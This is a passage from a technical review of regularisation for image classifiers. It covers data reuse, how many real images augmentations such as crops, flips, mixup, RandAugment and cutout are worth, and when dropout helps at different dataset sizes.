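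Reused data do not work as well as fresh data in every setting. Nakkiran and colleagues give an example of linear regression with 1,000 inputs and 20 examples, where training on fresh data works far better than reusing data. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) constructs problems in which overfitting can begin immediately after the first pass. For networks that judge whether two inputs are similar, *Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) found that how closely results on reused data match those on fresh data depends on the architecture and the loss.

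Even for image classifiers, reuse lowered accuracy more when there were few images or no augmentation. STL-10, Imagenette and Imagewoof each have less than a fifth of the 50,000 images in the main experiment, so reuse probably lowers accuracy on them by more than three points.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested a different regulariser, the random noise from training on small batches, using CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and a collection of web text. Small batches eventually gave better test results than large ones when data were repeated, but this advantage disappeared with fresh data when networks were compared after the same number of steps. For ImageNet, they approximated fresh data with ten augmented epochs. Weight decay, however, could still improve results with fresh data. Some regularisers evidently do more than limit overfitting, so they need not become useless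 as the dataset grows.

### Data, passes and capacity

On this account, a regulariser should help less as the number of different images grows, and more as the number of passes through them or the network's capacity grows. The variety of the images could also matter indirectly, because a new image that is almost identical to an old one is not much better than a repeat.

The effect of dataset size is the easiest to test, because the same network can be trained on random samples of different sizes from one dataset. Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, trained a network to answer ten questions about the shapes of galaxies, using 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 180,000 training images and six levels of augmentation. On the question of how tightly a galaxy's spiral arms wind, the network trained with cropping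 alone trailed the others by more than ten points at the smallest size and by only a few at the largest. The gap narrowed similarly on most of the other questions. This is a much cleaner comparison than STL-10 against ImageNet, because the random samples differed in size but not in the kind of galaxy they contained.

The smallest dataset does not always gain the most from regularisation. *Equally Critical* (2025) reports that, in ordinary training with few images per class, random cropping and resizing helped at several sample sizes, while colour changes and mixup did not. This fits mixup's poor results on STL-10 and suggests that some methods help only once a network has enough data.

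The number of passes matters because a single pass reuses no data. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan solved a mathematical model of training in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), and in that model the gap between training and test loss builds up gradually as data is reused. Augmentation can offset the effect of reuse. In the force-field experiments, augmentation over 100 epochs restored the rate of improvement that networks had shown with fresh data.

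Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved for a form of linear regression that each pass is nearly as good as new data while the number of passes is well below the logarithm of the dataset size. Far above it, further passes add almost nothing. In their language-model experiments, the number of useful passes also grew logarithmically with dataset size. If image classifiers behave similarly, more of the 90 epochs would be wasted on STL-10's 5,000 images than on ImageNet.

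The shrinkage example also shows why capacity matters. Suppose we estimate ten numbers instead of one, with 500 measurements of each, and their squared values still add up to 1. The total error of the plain averages is 2, and the best shrinkage cuts it to 0.67, exactly as for one number with 50 measurements. Extra weights that add noise but little signal therefore make a regulariser more valuable.

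Experiments disagree about how a model's size affects the weight decay it needs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that a language model with 1.4 billion weights needed twice as much weight decay as one with 300 million, even though the larger model made half as many passes over the data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that models need more weight decay when they make more passes, but the increase was greatest in small models.

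Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, combined all three influences in one formula. They trained hundreds of language models with up to 1 billion weights for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

to the test loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of weights, U is the amount of distinct text and P is a constant fitted to the results. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but it also increased the loss in single-pass training. Strong weight decay is therefore worthwhile only when the repetition term is large enough to outweigh that cost, which means many passes, a large model or little data. This is the closest match to the three predictions, although it concerns text and the models made far fewer passes than most image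 classifiers.

Repetition can also be useful in itself, which does not follow from the Deep Bootstrap account. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), networks failed to learn a multiplication task from 600 million examples used once each. With the same training budget, networks reached 92% accuracy when 25 million of their examples were used 18 times each.

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect for networks that learn from satellite images without labels. After each network had processed 100 million images, counting repeats, those trained on a random subset of 750,000 beat those trained on the full collection by 2.1 points for a small network and 4.0 for a large one, even though they had seen each image about 133 times. Augmentation remained important. In a related experiment with the same subset size and number of images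 processed, weaker augmentation lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 89.1%.

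## How many real images is augmentation worth?

Augmentation makes each repeat of a training image slightly different. An altered拷 repeat is more useful than an exact one, but usually less useful than a new photograph. One way to measure augmentation's value is to count the extra real images needed to raise accuracy by the same amount. In an experiment with 48,000 small images, random crops and flips together were worth almost three extra images for every original. This ratio varies with dataset size and with how well the changes match the ways real images differ.

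### How the augmentations work

A random flip mirrors the image left to right with a probability of one half. Random cropping of a 32 × 32 image usually means adding a blank border four pixels wide, then cutting out a 32 × 32 window at a random position. This shifts the object by up to four pixels in each direction and may remove a strip at the edge. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows, so cropping and flipping together give 162 versions of each image. For ImageNet, random cropping usually means cutting out a rectangle of random size and shape and resizing it to a fixed square, which gives far more versions.

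Mixup blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, and their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, with the same weight λ:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here x lists an image's pixel values, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The program pairs each batch with a shuffled copy of itself, blends the pairs using a random λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and trains on the result. The value of α sets the strength of the blending. All values of λ between 0 and 1 are equally likely when α = 1, but a small α makes most blends consist almost entirely of one image. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR and 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet. Blending only images of the same class did not produce the same gains.

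Mixup makes memorisation harder. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones, the ordinary network fitted nearly all the false labels and finished with a test error of 44.6%. Very strong mixup reduced the final error to 12.7%, compared with 15.5% for dropout.

Unlike a flip, mixup doesn't encode a fact about photographs. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup is equivalent to a fixed change to each image and label plus random noise that averages to zero. The fixed change pulls every example towards the dataset average, much as shrinkage pulls an estimate towards zero. This can leave a bias that more data does not remove. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are positive in a quarter and three quarters of cases respectively. A logistic (S-shaped) curve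 can match both shares exactly. Mixup adds inputs between −1 and 1 whose average labels lie on a straight line, and the logistic curve that best fits these blends no longer matches the original shares.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) designed RandAugment to replace methods that search through about 10³² possible augmentation policies. After the usual crop and flip, RandAugment picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them in turn, all at the same magnitude M. The list includes rotation, shearing, shifting, changes to colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and leaving the image unchanged. With N = 2 there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. The maximum magnitude was originally 10, but Cubuk and colleagues tried values up to 30. Only N and M need tuning, so trying a few combinations is enough.

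### Why a copy is worth less than a new photograph

A cropped and mirrored photograph of a beagle still shows the same dog in the same pose and light. Training on it can make a network less sensitive to position, but it adds no information about other beagles. Hernández-García and König (2018) point out in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* that augmented images are not independent of their originals, so the effective number of examples grows more slowly than the number of images.

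The averages from the previous section show how this works. Suppose that each of n independent measurements comes in k versions, and that the errors of any two versions of the same measurement have a correlation of ρ. The average of all nk values is then as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With ρ = 0.25, four versions of each are worth 2.3 independent measurements, and no number of versions is worth more than four. Neural networks do not simply average images, but augmentation has similar diminishing returns for them.

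### Exchange rates between augmentation and data

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured these returns on CINIC-10, a larger stand-in for CIFAR-10 with about 200,000 images. They first trained ResNet-18 networks without augmentation on random subsets of 1,000 to 192,000 images, which showed how accuracy rises with real data. They then trained networks with augmentation and looked up how many unaugmented images gave the same accuracy. If $f_{\text{ref}}(n)$ and $f_{\text{aug}}(n)$ are the accuracies without and with augmentation on n images, the augmentation is worth

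$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big) - n$$

extra images. To estimate the two functions, they fitted curves of the form $an^{-c}+b$ to the results. Every network trained for 60,000 steps of 128 images, whatever the size of its dataset, so the larger datasets did not also mean longer training.

The table gives the exchange rates for 48,000 images. A rate of 2 means that a network trained on 48,000 images with augmentation did as well as one trained on 96,000 images without it. In the middle columns, fixed augmented versions of the images replaced the originals.

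| Augmentation | One fixed version | Four fixed versions | New random version each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Random crop | 0.98 | 2.36 | 2.59 |
| Crop and flip | 0.99 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| Vertical flip | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| Colour jitter | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RandAugment alone | 0.88 | 1.91 | 2.49 |
| RandAugment, crop and flip | 0.84 | 2.65 | about 4 |

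The last rate is uncertain because the largest reference set was only four times as large as the base set. Four fixed versions already provided much of the benefit of cropping and flipping. Adding a mirror image of each original was nearly as good as adding new photographs, with a rate of 1.89. Colour jitter and blur made the dataset less useful, and RandAugment alone helped less than cropping and flipping.

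Cubuk and colleagues compared RandAugment with adding real images on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. A small network reached 96.7% accuracy on the core set with standard training, 98.2% with the extra images, and 98.3% with RandAugment on the core set alone. A larger network did slightly better with the extra images (98.5%) than with RandAugment (98.3%). RandAugment improved accuracy about as much as an eightfold increase in data, though the extra images were easy and the RandAugment runs also blanked out part of each image.

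### How the rate changes with dataset size

Geiping and colleagues found that strong augmentation loses its value sooner than mild augmentation. TrivialAugment, which adds one randomly chosen change to the usual crop and flip, was worth the most, about 100,000 extra images, when the dataset had around 50,000. Its value then fell faster than that of any other method they plotted. Horizontal flips were worth less on small datasets, but the fitted curves suggest that they remain useful up to about 350,000 images, which is an extrapolation because CINIC-10 is much smaller.

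An augmentation can keep the same exchange rate while its effect on accuracy gets smaller. In the earlier pooling example, the data always counted double and the error always halved, but the absolute gain shrank as the dataset grew. An augmentation that gives only a small gain on ImageNet may therefore still be worth many images there. Geiping and colleagues also fitted curves for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but they note that a proper conversion would need reference networks trained on an even larger dataset.

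Wider versions of ResNet-18 gained more from augmentation, which fits the expectation that larger networks need more regularisation. ResNet and VGG networks had similar rates.

### When augmentation misses the real variation

Flipping an image horizontally leaves a church recognisable, but it often turns a letter into a different letter or an unrecognisable shape. When Geiping and colleagues applied random horizontal flips to 48,000 handwritten digits, the rate was 0.40, meaning that each image was worth 0.40 of an image used without flips. For handwritten letters the rate was 0.16, so the network did no better than one trained on about 8,000 letters without flips.

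The rate also depends on the test images. When the test images came from CIFAR-10, which processes them slightly differently from CINIC-10, the rate for RandAugment alone rose from 2.49 to about 4, while the rate for horizontal flips fell from 1.88 to 1.66. On deliberately corrupted test images, the fitted curves suggest that no number of ordinary photographs could replace RandAugment, while random crops had a rate below 1.

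Augmentation can also help without imitating real variation. Geiping and colleagues built a task with ten classes, each consisting only of rotated copies of one photograph. No rotation produces a cropped or mirrored copy, yet cropping and flipping each improved test accuracy. Part of the benefit may come from randomness during training. Random augmentation kept the weight updates noisier late in training, and the finished networks were less sensitive to small changes in their weights. Both effects usually accompany better test accuracy, but the experiments don't establish that they cause it. On small and medium datasets, networks built to ignore mirroring did worse than networks trained with random flips, but they caught up on large datasets. This suggests that flips also have a regularising effect that fades as datasets grow.

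### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures that together indicate whether an augmentation will help. Affinity describes how familiar augmented images look to a network trained without augmentation. It is that network's accuracy on augmented validation images minus its accuracy on the originals:

$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}).$$

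If network m scores 90% on the original images and 72% on the augmented ones, the augmentation's affinity is −18 points. Its diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with it, so diversity is high when the augmented images are hard to fit.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues computed both measures for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy well by itself, but among augmentations with similar scores on one measure, those with higher scores on the other generally did better. Some augmentations with an affinity below −15 points still raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two points. Rotating images by 60 degrees worked best when done only some of the time, because rotating more often made the images less familiar and rotating less often added too little diversity.

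They also applied each augmentation just once and then trained on the fixed results. Almost every augmentation lowered accuracy this way, and the few small gains were within the noise. So the benefit comes from having more distinct images, not from the distortion itself. Timing can matter too. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so only for the first third of training raised it slightly above the baseline.

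The measures are more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because computing diversity requires fully training a network, and by then its test accuracy is easy to measure directly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,024 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found that augmentation tended to have larger effects on the smaller sets, but they did not publish those results.

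### How much it helps and how strong it should be

Let $A_n(M)$ be the test accuracy after training on n images with RandAugment at magnitude M, and let $A_n$ be the accuracy with standard augmentation only. The benefit of RandAugment is the largest value of $A_n(M) - A_n$ over all M, and the best magnitude is the M that gives this value. As n grows, one can rise while the other falls.

Cubuk and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels, on subsets of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging results over 20 random initialisations. Smaller sets could gain more from augmentation, with improvements of 3.0% compared with 1.5%. But across eight training-set sizes, the best augmentation magnitude rose steadily with the number of images. By contrast, the ideal strength of a penalty on large weights in simple models falls as the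 training set grows.

Their main results, in per cent, allow a comparison with ImageNet. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that RandAugment removed.

| Dataset | Network | Standard augmentation | With RandAugment | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 20% |
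| CIFAR-10, full | Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, full | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 31% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 5% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 6% |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation's gain in points shrank by about two thirds as the dataset grew, but the share of errors it removed did not shrink. On ImageNet, the gain in points was similar to that on the full CIFAR-10, but augmentation removed a much smaller share of the errors. Dataset size alone doesn't explain this contrast, because ImageNet has more images in total but only about a quarter as many per class, and the networks and training also differed.

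Cubuk and colleagues suggest that small datasets need a lower magnitude because aggressive augmentation leaves too little signal relative to noise. With only 100 images per class, a network may have too few clear examples to tell the features of a class from the distortions, whereas with thousands it sees the same features recur under varying distortions. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding in *Equally Critical* that mixup and colour changes did not help when there were few images per class, but Cubuk and colleagues did not test it. Training length is another possible explanation, because a fixed number of epochs gives a small dataset fewer training steps, and heavily distorted images take longer to learn. Comparing magnitudes after the same number of steps would help to separate the two explanations.

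The decline of TrivialAugment on larger datasets is consistent with the rising magnitude that Cubuk and colleagues found. The number of real images TrivialAugment was worth peaked at a training set size of around 50,000, the size of the full CIFAR-10 training set, so they may have seen only the rising part of the curve.

### Augmentation against weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König trained several networks with and without augmentation, and with and without the combination of weight decay and dropout. Their "light" augmentation flipped images and shifted them by up to 10% of their size. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy, in per cent, of All-CNN, a network made almost entirely of convolutional layers.

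| Training images | Neither | Weight decay and dropout | Light augmentation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 84.53 | 90.04 | 93.26 | 93.26 |
| 25,000 | 78.61 | 85.88 | 90.21 | 90.30 |
| 5,000 | 60.97 | 67.19 | 78.29 | 76.03 |
| 500 | 38.89 | 27.53 | 44.35 | 37.18 |

Augmentation alone beat weight decay and dropout at every size. Its gain was largest, at 17 points, with 5,000 images, the size of STL-10, and was only about five points with 500. Augmentation removed between 44% and 56% of the errors at the three larger sizes but just 9% at the smallest, so very small datasets may have too little information for augmentation to help much. The results for Wide-ResNet-28-10 were broadly similar. However, Hernández-García and König averaged each prediction over ten lightly augmented versions of the test image, which may favour networks trained on such versions.

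The paper concludes that weight decay and dropout adapt poorly to smaller datasets. The table supports this for networks trained with augmentation, and at 500 images with or without it. But with 5,000 images and no augmentation, weight decay and dropout added six points of accuracy. The paper's more negative summary compares each network's accuracy with its own accuracy on the full dataset, which penalises methods that did well there.

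Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, suggest that the weight decay and dropout settings, which they did not retune, suited only the full dataset. The number of epochs also stayed the same, so All-CNN took about 1,400 training steps with 500 images and roughly 137,000 with the full set. The regularised networks may have had too little time to learn.

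A "heavier" scheme added rotation, scaling, shearing and changes to contrast and brightness. Without weight decay or dropout, it beat light augmentation by 0.3 points on the full dataset, 1.6 points with 5,000 images and 3.3 points with 500. The explanation based on signal and noise would suggest the opposite trend, although the heavier scheme may still have been mild compared with RandAugment at a high magnitude.

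On ImageNet, light augmentation raised All-CNN's accuracy from 56.5% to 63.8% and a Wide-ResNet's from 61.3% to 69.8%. The runs were short (25 and 20 epochs) and used reduced images, but they are still strong evidence against the broadest form of Bertoin and Rachelson's conjecture, that ImageNet's variety removes all need for augmentation. The heavier scheme did slightly worse than the light one, so the conjecture may still hold for some augmentations beyond the light scheme.

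### Cutout on STL-10

Cutout blanks out a square at a random position in each training image, so the network cannot rely on a single part of an object. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, tested it on STL-10's 5,000 labelled images, with and without basic augmentation. For basic augmentation, they added a 12-pixel border, cropped back to 96 × 96 pixels and flipped half the images. They trained a 16-layer Wide-ResNet with dropout for 1,000 epochs. The figures are percentage test errors averaged over five runs.

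| | Without cutout | With cutout |
|---|---|---|
| No basic augmentation | 23.48 | 20.77 |
| Crop and flip | 14.21 | 12.74 |

Cropping and flipping removed 39% of the errors. Cutout removed about 12% of the errors when used alone, and 10% of those that remained after cropping and flipping. These shares are similar, but Cutout's gain in percentage points fell from 2.7 to 1.5 when cropping and flipping were already in use. An added augmentation therefore looks more valuable in percentage points when the baseline is weak.

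Bertoin and Rachelson tested CLOP on STL-10 with flips but without random crops. CLOP shifts the contents of feature maps by small distances, and random cropping shifts the image itself, so their benefits probably overlap. Nobody has yet shown how much of CLOP's 5.6-point gain would remain with random cropping. Cutout is another method that works better on small images. Cubuk and colleagues report that it substantially improves results on CIFAR and SVHN but not on ImageNet.

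### A theory of why augmentation helps

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two effects of augmentation. Cropping, cutout and colour changes can remove a feature from an image, and mixup blends in features from another class.

Li and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify it. Most images show both features, but a few show mainly one. They assume a three-layer convolutional network, many classes, and a training set much larger than the number of classes. They prove that under ordinary training the network learns only one feature per class. Which one it learns depends largely on the random starting weights. The network then classifies images with both features correctly but gets about half of the one-feature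 images wrong. If augmentation sometimes removes a feature, the network has to learn both, and it classifies nearly all images correctly.

For mixup, they prove that the network responds more strongly to the features of each class, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 - C_2 - C_3},$$

where $C_2$ is how much blending weakens an image's own features and $C_3$ is how much it strengthens features from other classes. With $C_2 = 0.2$ and $C_3 = 0.1$, the factor is 2. This improves accuracy on noisy test images but not on ordinary ones.

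Their experiments only partly match these predictions. On CIFAR-100, random cropping raised a VGG-16's accuracy from 63.7% to 69.3%, and adding mixup raised it further to 71.4%. But mixup alone raised accuracy to 67.4% on the ordinary test images, where the theorem predicts no gain. Real photographs may be noisy enough to count as noisy images in the model, but Li and colleagues don't show this. They tested only CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the theorems don't describe how the benefit changes with dataset size.

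Under this model, variety in the dataset could replace augmentation. Cropping out an aircraft's nose creates a training image that shows only the tail, but a varied dataset may already contain many real photographs like that. If there were enough of them, a classifier might learn both features without augmentation. This would support Bertoin and Rachelson's conjecture for augmentations that remove features, though the theorems cover only datasets in which such photographs are rare.

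## When does dropout help an image classifier?

Unlike augmentation, dropout does not change the training images. It tends to help large networks trained for many passes over a moderate amount of data, and to hurt small networks that already fit their training set poorly. On ImageNet it can help or hurt, depending on the network.

### How dropout works

Let q be the probability of keeping a unit, so that 1 − q is the drop rate. For each training example, the program draws a number $r_j$ for every unit j in the layer, which is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. It then replaces the unit's activation $a_j$ with

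$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{r_j\,a_j}{q}.$$

With q = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6. Dividing by q keeps the average at 3, so the next layer receives inputs on the usual scale. At test time, the program leaves all activations unchanged. Software libraries use this version, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls "inverted dropout". In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) left out the division and instead multiplied the outgoing weights by q at test time, which has the same effect if the learning rate and starting weights are rescaled to match.

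Each time dropout randomly removes units, it leaves a thinned network. Dropout on n units can produce $2^n$ thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and the full network approximates the average of their predictions. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average the predictions of about 50 thinned networks to match the full network's accuracy.

Dropout also makes training noisier, and Srivastava and colleagues found that it typically takes two to three times as long. They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than usual, high momentum (which carries part of each weight update over to the next), and layers at least 1/q times as wide, where q is the probability of keeping a unit. Adding dropout to an existing network without changing anything else is therefore not a fair test of it.

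### Why the drop rate should fall as data grow

Linear regression shows exactly what dropout penalises. Suppose that a model predicts $y_i$ as the sum of the inputs $x_{ij}$ times the weights $w_j$, with dropout on the inputs. The multiplier $r_{ij}/q$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − q)/q. The expected squared error for each example is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance that dropout adds. Because the draws are independent, that variance is the sum of $w_j^2x_{ij}^2(1-q)/q$ over the inputs. Adding up all n examples gives

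$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is an L2 penalty that is stronger for the weights on inputs with large values. Both terms grow at the same rate with the number of examples, n, so at a fixed drop rate the penalty does not weaken relative to the loss as the dataset grows. But in simple models the best penalty per example falls as 1/n, so the drop rate should fall too.

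Estimating one number from noisy measurements, as in the earlier example, is a regression with a single input that always equals 1. Dropout with keep probability q then multiplies the plain average by exactly q, so the best keep probability is the best shrinkage factor. The table uses the same noise and signal as that example.

| Measurements | Best drop rate | Error without dropout | Error at the best rate | Error at a drop rate of 50% |
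|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 17% | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.30 |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.001996 | 0.25 |

Dropping half the inputs works nearly as well as possible with 50 measurements but very badly with 50,000. Dropout does much less harm to neural networks, partly because they can spread a feature over several units. If K identical inputs share a weight equally, the penalty is K times smaller than if one input carried the whole weight. No such exact formula is known for deep networks, so the best dropout rate has to be found by experiment.

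In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) learned the drop rates during training. Their loss includes a term that pushes the rates towards 50%, and its influence shrinks as the dataset grows. They fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on a straight line. The learned rates were close to 50% with 10 points and between 20% and 40% with 10,000. The rates fell with more data, as expected, but the method is designed to estimate uncertainty realistically, so they may not be the rates that give the highest accuracy.

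Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*. They trained a tiny vision transformer on different amounts of ImageNet data, and three sizes of transformer on all of it, trying drop rates in steps of five percentage points. The best rate fell with more data and rose with a larger network, and it was zero when there was enough data or the network was small enough. Every run took 4,000 training steps without augmentation, so training on more images also meant fewer passes over each one, which could explain part of the trend with data size.

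*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) derives the best dropout rate for the early training of a two-layer network. In this setting, dropout helps when the labels are noisy or the learning rate is high, and it helps in more cases when the network has more hidden units.

### Can a dataset be too small for dropout?

Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout helped most on datasets of intermediate size. They trained the same network, with about four million weights, on random MNIST subsets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images, always dropping half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. Dropout did not improve the test error with 100 or 500 images. With more images, the gain rose and later declined. They suggest that the network could memorise a few hundred images despite the noise from dropout, and that overfitting was no longer much of a problem with very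 many images.

*Categorical Perception* (2020) predicts that dropout should hurt when there are too few examples to learn how the classes differ. The dataset size at which this happens must depend on the network and the task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports a toy test with 12 training images in which accuracy averaged 62.8% without dropout and 70.2% with it over eight runs. The spread between runs was seven to eight points, so the gain is uncertain.

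The decline in dropout's benefit on large datasets is also less clear than it looks, because test error itself falls as data grow. On the full MNIST training set, adding dropout to an L2 penalty cut the error from 1.62% to 1.25%, a drop of 0.37 points that removed 23% of the errors. On SVHN, a house-number dataset with about 600,000 training images, dropout in all layers cut the error by 35%, from 3.95% to 2.55%. The reductions on the much smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets were 16% and 14%.

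Dropout removed only 5% of the errors on a set of newswire articles. Srivastava and colleagues suggest this is because the set is large, with more than 200,000 training examples. That explanation is doubtful, because dropout helped most on the house-number set, which is even larger. They also report strong ImageNet results with dropout, but none for the same network without it, so their results don't show how much dropout contributed there.

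### Ten to 1,280 images per class

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, tested small datasets more thoroughly. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN, with 10 to 1,280 images in each of ten classes. Three of their networks had four convolutional layers and one dense layer, with about 27,000, 102,000 and 398,000 weights on CIFAR-10. The fourth was a ResNet-20, which has 273,000 weights but needs more computation than the other three. They applied dropout only at the last layer of the three plain networks, at drop rates of 0, 40% and 70%.

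The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Plain" is the largest of the three plain networks, "dropout" means a drop rate of 70%, and "augmentation" means random cropping and flipping.

| Images per class | Plain | Plain, dropout | Plain, dropout and augmentation | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.1 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
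| 40 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 31.9 | 38.5 |
| 160 | 50.6 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 44.7 | 60.3 |
| 640 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 62.3 | 79.4 |
| 1,280 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 71.5 | 84.8 |

Dropout helped at every dataset size, but it removed only 3% of the errors with 10 images per class, compared with 11% with 1,280. With 640 per class it removed 9%, close to the 11% it removed on STL-10, which has 500 per class.

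On SVHN, as on MNIST, the gain from dropout rose and then fell as the training set grew. For the largest plain network, it was 3.9 points with 10 images per class, 9.2 with 40 and 2.5 with 1,280. The share of errors removed fell only slightly, from 21% with 40 images per class to 18% with 1,280. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout improved the same network's accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and heavy dropout slightly lowered the smallest network's accuracy at several training-set sizes.

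Larger networks did not benefit more from dropout. On CIFAR-10, a drop rate of 70% added a little over three points on average to each of the three plain networks, although the largest has about 15 times as many weights as the smallest. This conflicts with the trend Liu and colleagues found for transformers. But using dropout only at the last layer may not reveal much about the capacity of earlier layers.

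Complexity mattered more for the choice of network. Without augmentation, even the smallest plain network with dropout beat ResNet-20 at up to 320 images per class, partly because ResNet-20 did not have dropout. With augmentation, ResNet-20 matched the largest plain network at 160 images per class and was well ahead by 640. Augmentation added 20 points to ResNet-20 at 320 images per class, far more than dropout added to any network on CIFAR-10.

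Brigato and Iocchi scored each run by its highest test accuracy at any point in training. This uses the test set to decide when to stop, so all the accuracies are somewhat too high. It probably also understates the value of dropout, because a network that overfits later in training keeps the score it had before overfitting.

These results seem to conflict with All-CNN's loss of 11 points from weight decay and dropout on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but the regularisation was very different. *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) reports that All-CNN used weight decay and dropped 20% of the input pixels and half of the activations after certain convolutional layers. Milder dropout in one layer can help even when heavy dropout throughout the network does harm.

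### Why a recent comparison found large losses

Opperman and colleagues compared regularisers using multilayer perceptrons for numerical records and convolutional networks for images. They report that dropout may be ineffective on smaller models and datasets. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that a network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The table covers the five image collections and the two sets of numerical records with the clearest gains.

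| Dataset | Examples | F1 without dropout | F1 with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 0.810 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.740 | 0.477 |
| Balls | 3,745 | 0.224 | 0.099 |
| Bean leaves | 1,167 | 0.561 | 0.470 |
| Shoes | 824 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Liver disease records | 25,000 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Telescope records | 19,020 | 0.861 | 0.867 |

The losses do not follow dataset size. They were largest on the two biggest image collections, where the networks were also the deepest, and negligible on the smallest. The CIFAR-10 result also contradicts the gains that Srivastava et al. and Brigato and Iocchi found on the same images.

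The training settings are the most likely reason that the network with dropout did worse. Opperman and colleagues tuned the drop rates separately, but used the same learning rate, momentum and number of epochs with and without dropout. On CIFAR-10 the momentum was 0.098, while Srivastava and colleagues recommend 0.95 to 0.99 with dropout. The search for drop rates must also have gone wrong, because a rate of zero in every layer gives the plain network, and a successful search should not end 26 points below that. The paper does not report the training scores needed to confirm that the networks underfitted.

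The choice of dropout function may also have contributed. In the dense layers, Opperman and colleagues used PyTorch's Dropout1d, which is meant for data arranged in channels. Applied directly to a batch of dense activations, it sets every unit to zero for some examples, whereas ordinary dropout zeroes a random subset of units in each example. The paper doesn't say whether the code rearranged the data first.

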